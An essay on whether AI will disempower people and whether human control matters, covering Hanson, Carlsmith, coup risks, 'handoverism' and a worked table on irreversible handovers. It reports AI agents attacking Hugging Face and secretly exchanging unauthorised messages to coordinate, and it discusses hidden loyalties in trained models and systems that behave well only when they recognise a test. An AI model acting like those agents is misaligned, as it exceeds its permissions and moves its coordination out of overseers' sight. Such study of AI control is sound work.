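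*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for how much a person is disempowered by taking advice from an AI system. It subtracts what she can now expect to achieve from what she could have achieved alone, judging both by the goals she began with. If she could have scored 60 alone and now scores 50, her disempowerment is 10. The paper also considers what she could still secure if she ignored the advice. Suppose she instead scores 75 with the advice, but after years of relying on it would score only 40 without it. The formula gives −15, which looks like a gain, although she has become much more dependent on the AI system.

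*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies similar effects in real conversations with chatbots and connects them to the larger argument. If teams of people and AI produced work more cheaply but that work reflected human values poorly, they could outcompete teams whose work reflected those values better.

The available tax figures do not show governments becoming less dependent on workers. The tax burden on the average single worker rose from 34.9 per cent in 2024 to 35.1 per cent in 2025, the highest since 2016. The OECD also reported that between 2023 and 2024, social security contributions grew as a share of the economy in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and that personal income tax revenue increased in 28. Governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures.

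These figures are only mildly reassuring. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Healthy wages and tax receipts in 2025 fit that path as well as they fit Long's more optimistic view. It might be more informative to find out how long a port, a tax office or an army could operate without its staff. If that time rose from two days to two years, the staff would have lost most of their leverage, even if their pay had risen every year.

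## Is more human control always better?

Whether people will lose control is a separate question from whether the loss would be bad. If dockers lost their leverage, for example, people who buy imported food might be glad that strikes no longer caused shortages. Someone could expect AI to take over most decisions and look forward to it, or think a takeover very unlikely and still regard it as the worst thing that could happen.

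### Control over oneself and over others

Most of the warnings treat control as a means to safety, but the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control can be bad even when it is safe. He divides control into several parts, including whether a thing follows a person's wishes, how well the person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene in it and stop it. Different people often have different parts of this control. Even if one person had all of them, that control might not be valuable, because in Nyholm's view its value depends on who controls what.

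People admire self-control for its own sake as well as for its results, much as they admire a violinist's control over her instrument. The Stoics treated self-control as part of virtue. Kant thought it was part of a person's inner worth, but good only in someone with a good will. Control over another adult, by contrast, is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

Nyholm applies both judgements to AI. If an AI system extends its user's own agency by pursuing her goals, then controlling it is a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and crashing a car. If an AI system were a person, controlling it would be more like owning a slave. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human could still be objectionable, because it would represent one person controlling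 another. Yet giving up that control might be dangerous. He advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as treating children with autism. This advice is harder to follow with chatbots, which have no bodies but talk like people.

Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody really wants complete control. A jealous man may want to decide whom his girlfriend meets, but not how often she blinks or how much cereal she eats. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat its purpose, since people use AI to avoid deciding every detail. They want what Vacek calls considerable control, which is extensive and dependable enough for the situation. She also denies that considerable control over another person is always wrong. A head of research should make sure her team does the work it was funded to do. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class, but not choose the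 pupil's friends. Vacek leaves open whether someone controlling a humanlike robot would be more like a reasonable employer or a toxic partner.

Her examples of acceptable control over other people may not carry over to AI. An employee can resign, and a parent's control is meant to benefit the child and ends when the child grows up. An AI system can't resign, and people control it mostly for their own benefit. These differences matter only if AI systems have interests, but if some do, people may have to choose between treating them well and keeping them safe for humans.

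### Hanson on unaligned descendants

Nyholm and Vacek assume that people have good reasons to want some control over AI. Robin Hanson questions whether people should want to control their successors at all. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that even without AI the future "was never going to be aligned" with the values people have now.

Hanson's argument has three premises. Culture can lead people to value very different things. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times today's pace, two years would bring as much change as a century does now, so people might grow old among younger and more powerful people whose values repelled them. The old might live quietly on their investments, but he says such hopes are "far from assured".

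On this view, no generation has controlled what its descendants valued, much as Garfinkel argues that no one chose agriculture. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of an unfamiliar future. In his experience, audiences are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in detail, and chatbots have given everyone an unusually detailed look at it. He adds that people who had foreseen past changes would probably have voted against most of them, so ignorance has helped progress. But if technology changed people's values along with their lives, people today are judging those changes by values that the changes produced, so their approval is weak evidence that their ancestors would have been wrong to vote no.

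In the Quillette magazine essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that AI systems are our descendants and not rival aliens. He uses "gene" for anything that shapes how people and their descendants behave, including culture as well as DNA. He says developers are giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, which those systems will pass on to the systems they help build. He compares people who fear AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case the emigrants' descendants one day attacked it. He also argues that insisting on perfect alignment amounts to demanding eternal slaves.

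Hanson supports this by saying that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants, however strange they are. But natural selection also favours having as many children as possible, and people who use contraception aren't making a moral mistake. His argument depends on AI systems acquiring the tendencies their developers intend, which developers can't yet verify. He also offered the reassurance that developers monitored AI agents frequently and in great detail, but OpenAI has since needed more than a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

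In September 2025, Hanson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025). In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution shaped humans to seek nourishing food, for example, but humans invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a powerful AI system would similarly want something nobody predicted, and would kill people to get it. They also argue that minds capable of joy are rare, so the world the AI made would contain little of value.

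Hanson replies that culture and natural selection will change human descendants too, so by the same reasoning they would also be joyless and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Since few people believe that, he concludes that the argument is flawed. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that training reveals at least something about later behaviour, and that people could keep rewarding and correcting AI systems long after building them.

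Readers disagreed about how well developers can predict an AI's behavior from its training. Falk Lieder thought the taste for sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gave animals a crude detector for sugar and anything similar enough would set it off. Developers might anticipate similar errors in AI. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. Both may be right, in which case developers could foresee some failures but would be unwise to rely on foreseeing the worst ones.

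Hanson's comparison with human descendants is strongest against people who fear all change. But children inherit their parents' kind of brain and body and usually grow up depending on them, while an AI system need not do either. Hanson asks his readers how sure they are that human descendants would be less likely than AI to kill earlier generations. Part of the answer is that powerful newcomers have often killed the people they displaced, as farmers did with hunter-gatherers, but most of the victims weren't the killers' own ancestors. The danger from AI therefore depends a great deal on whether AI systems will treat people as their parents or as strangers who are in the way.

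### Carlsmith's reply

To "other" people is to treat them as alien because they belong to a different group. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, sets out Hanson's accusation as an argument:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans. They think the systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless.
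2. In fact, neither is true.
3. So their greater fear of AI is arbitrary loyalty to their own group.

Carlsmith mainly disputes the second step. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble people because developers will train them for human roles, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith replies that a system can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and that laws may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the physical power.

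One reader added that Hanson also doubts AI systems would unite against people. Clever humans could in principle defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one side, and an AI system plotting against people would risk exposure each time it approached another. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against Hanson's view. According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, about 700 OpenAI agents took part, and METR and Redwood Research found that they had exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan it. But those agents came from one company and were working on similar tasks, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

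Carlsmith also thinks some differences justify fear. A person can tolerate a neighbour with strange tastes and still fear one who likes killing. If AI systems killed people to make room for their own civilisation, they would wrong those people, however valuable that civilisation turned out to be. Hanson's point that values always drift doesn't make such killing acceptable.

Carlsmith finds the drift of human values harder to dismiss. Hanson's readers may be glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make later generations share Greek values. But nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be just as glad that nobody had stopped their values from taking hold. Carlsmith suggests asking what the Greeks themselves would think of later values if they understood everything. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing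 its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, people today might be horrified by their descendants' values even after understanding them fully, and Carlsmith thinks this would be a reason for more control over the future.

Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion. In an earlier essay in the same series on otherness and control, he described how distrust of both nature and intelligence can lead people to want extreme control over the universe, which is also what the dangerous AI system wants in Yudkowsky's account. Carlsmith thinks people are right to be wary of anyone who seeks so much power, and he wants to leave room for moral progress. People can want to prevent AI systems from killing people without wanting to decide what everyone will value in 500 years, which would require much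 more control.

### Whose control?

Even if people controlled AI perfectly, most of them could still end up with less control over their own lives. According to O'Sullivan in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses dictate workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. The software does what the managers want and gives them more control over the workers.

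In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to seize a country, possibly even an established democracy. AI could make such a group less dependent on other people's cooperation in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve him, and those models might pass on that loyalty when they help train their successors. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, designing weapons and planning.

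This is a forecast, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. But their recommendations show why "more human control" can be a misleading aim. They include having developers train models to refuse to help with coups, having outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions. Suppose a general orders a fleet of AI-controlled drones to surround parliament, and the drones refuse. Voters keep control of the government because the general has lost some control over the drones. If the company that made the drones wrote the rule they followed, the voters also have to trust the company.

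Altman wrote in September 2026 that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use a very powerful AI system to impose their worldview on everyone else. Remedies for one danger can worsen the other. If a single company had the only advanced models, a government could supervise them more easily, but the company would be immensely powerful. If everyone could download such models, power would be more widely spread, but nobody could recall them. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges this tension, rejecting both a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people and one in which one or a few companies control the economy.

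O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, distrusts such statements. He argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and that the warnings make them look like indispensable guardians while distracting the public from surveillance and bad working conditions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that profit mattered more than the company's mission. He wants citizens' assemblies and workers to have real authority over how others use AI. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) similarly argue that sensational stories about uncontrollable AI obscure the question of how to govern it.

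The board episode is good evidence about who controlled OpenAI in 2023, but not about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, because a person can profit from a warning that is true. Turing and Wiener had no AI companies when they gave their warnings. O'Sullivan also contrasts real harms with theoretical ones, but that distinction became harder to draw once AI agents had broken into real companies. His question about who gets to decide is still a good one, and it applies equally to people who believe the warnings.

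### Handing over on purpose

People might also give up control deliberately. The most modest proposals concern safety research. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human, to help align AI systems far more capable than people. Such a researcher could work quickly, and many copies could run at once. But if people can't tell whether it is aligned, they also have reason to doubt its methods for aligning other systems. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people would have to check work they had handed over because a machine could do it better. They could more safely accept results that are easy to verify, such as a demonstration that a monitor has a particular flaw.

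A bolder idea is to let AI govern. In a November newsletter, Parekh (2026) described "handoverism", a new word in Silicon Valley for the belief that humanity will or should choose to hand control of its future to AI. His illustration names five versions, including "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of power. Under "Night Watchman", the AI might only prevent wars, while under "God", people would have no say in anything the AI chose to decide.

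*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported on a dispute between AI companies over this idea. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei agreed that humans would and should hand over authority safely. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

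Amodei replied the same day, opposing handing government to AI but defending letting it do particular tasks with less supervision, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The article reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. His distinction is sensible, since people can ride in driverless cars without giving up their right to vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose their influence through many separate decisions to automate tasks, even if nobody decides to let AI govern. One of Amodei's examples, writing software from start to finish, includes some of the work of building the next AI system. He said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit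 its ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

Altman had publicly taken the opposite side. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quoted him on 4 November as writing that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He had sounded more relaxed in February, when Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, reported that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. The two positions are compatible if a human board could overrule or dismiss that system. But the head of OpenAI helps decide which models to train and when to pause, so an AI system in that job would help decide how powerful its successors became.

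On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that control was a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they thought even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

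To set the thresholds, it proposed using *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Companies can compare their models' perplexity if they test them on the same text in the same way. But perplexity doesn't measure whether anyone can stop a model. It is also an odd way to compare AI with people, because researchers found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans did.

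The education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh if the thresholds are binding, since a company that failed to show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But because the limit rises as confidence grows, its strictness depends on who judges that confidence, and AI companies have a financial interest in judging it to be high.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most companies dislike the idea of handing control to AI but have no better plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested using aligned AI to monitor misaligned AI and stay ahead of it. According to Mowshowitz, this would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is worse, except not building superintelligent AI. He may be too quick to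 dismiss partial measures, but nobody in the dispute has explained how people would keep control of systems they couldn't understand or safely switch off.

### Choices that can't be undone

Suppose voters knew all this and chose by a large majority to let an AI system govern them permanently. They would be exercising control when they voted, since they would get the outcome they chose. But afterward they would have no control over what the system did, including whether it kept its promises.

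People can make an irreversible choice and still control later ones. If they eradicate a disease, they may never be able to bring it back, but they can still choose what to do about everything else. The problem arises when people give up the ability to choose. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who sells himself into slavery defeats the purpose of letting him decide for himself. Ulysses also gave up control when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, but only until the ship had passed. Similarly, a handover of control to AI could have an end date, but the date would mean little unless people could still enforce it then.

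A permanent handover might still be worth it if AI governed much better than people do. As an invented example, suppose life scores 70 under human government, 100 under a good AI ruler and 0 under a bad one. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that the ruler is good, and that delaying or reversing the handover lowers the score by 5 points.

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep human government | 70 |
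| Hand over permanently now | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| Wait until people know whether the ruler is good, then decide | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89 |
| Hand over now, and take control back if the ruler is bad | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 65 = 93 |

In this example, handing over permanently scores higher than keeping human government, but both of the choices that let people correct a mistake score higher still. If a bad ruler scored −100 instead of 0 because it killed people, an immediate permanent handover would score 60, less than human government. Waiting helps only if people learn something. With the original score of 0, if tests couldn't distinguish a good ruler from one that behaved well because it recognised the test, people who waited and then handed over anyway would score 75, less than if they had handed over immediately.

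The table also treats everyone as one person. A man who sells himself into slavery mainly harms himself, but voters who permanently hand over power also decide for those who voted against it and for everyone born later. A decision not to build superintelligence is easier to reverse because a later generation can still build it, but that would be too late for people who had already died of diseases it could have cured.
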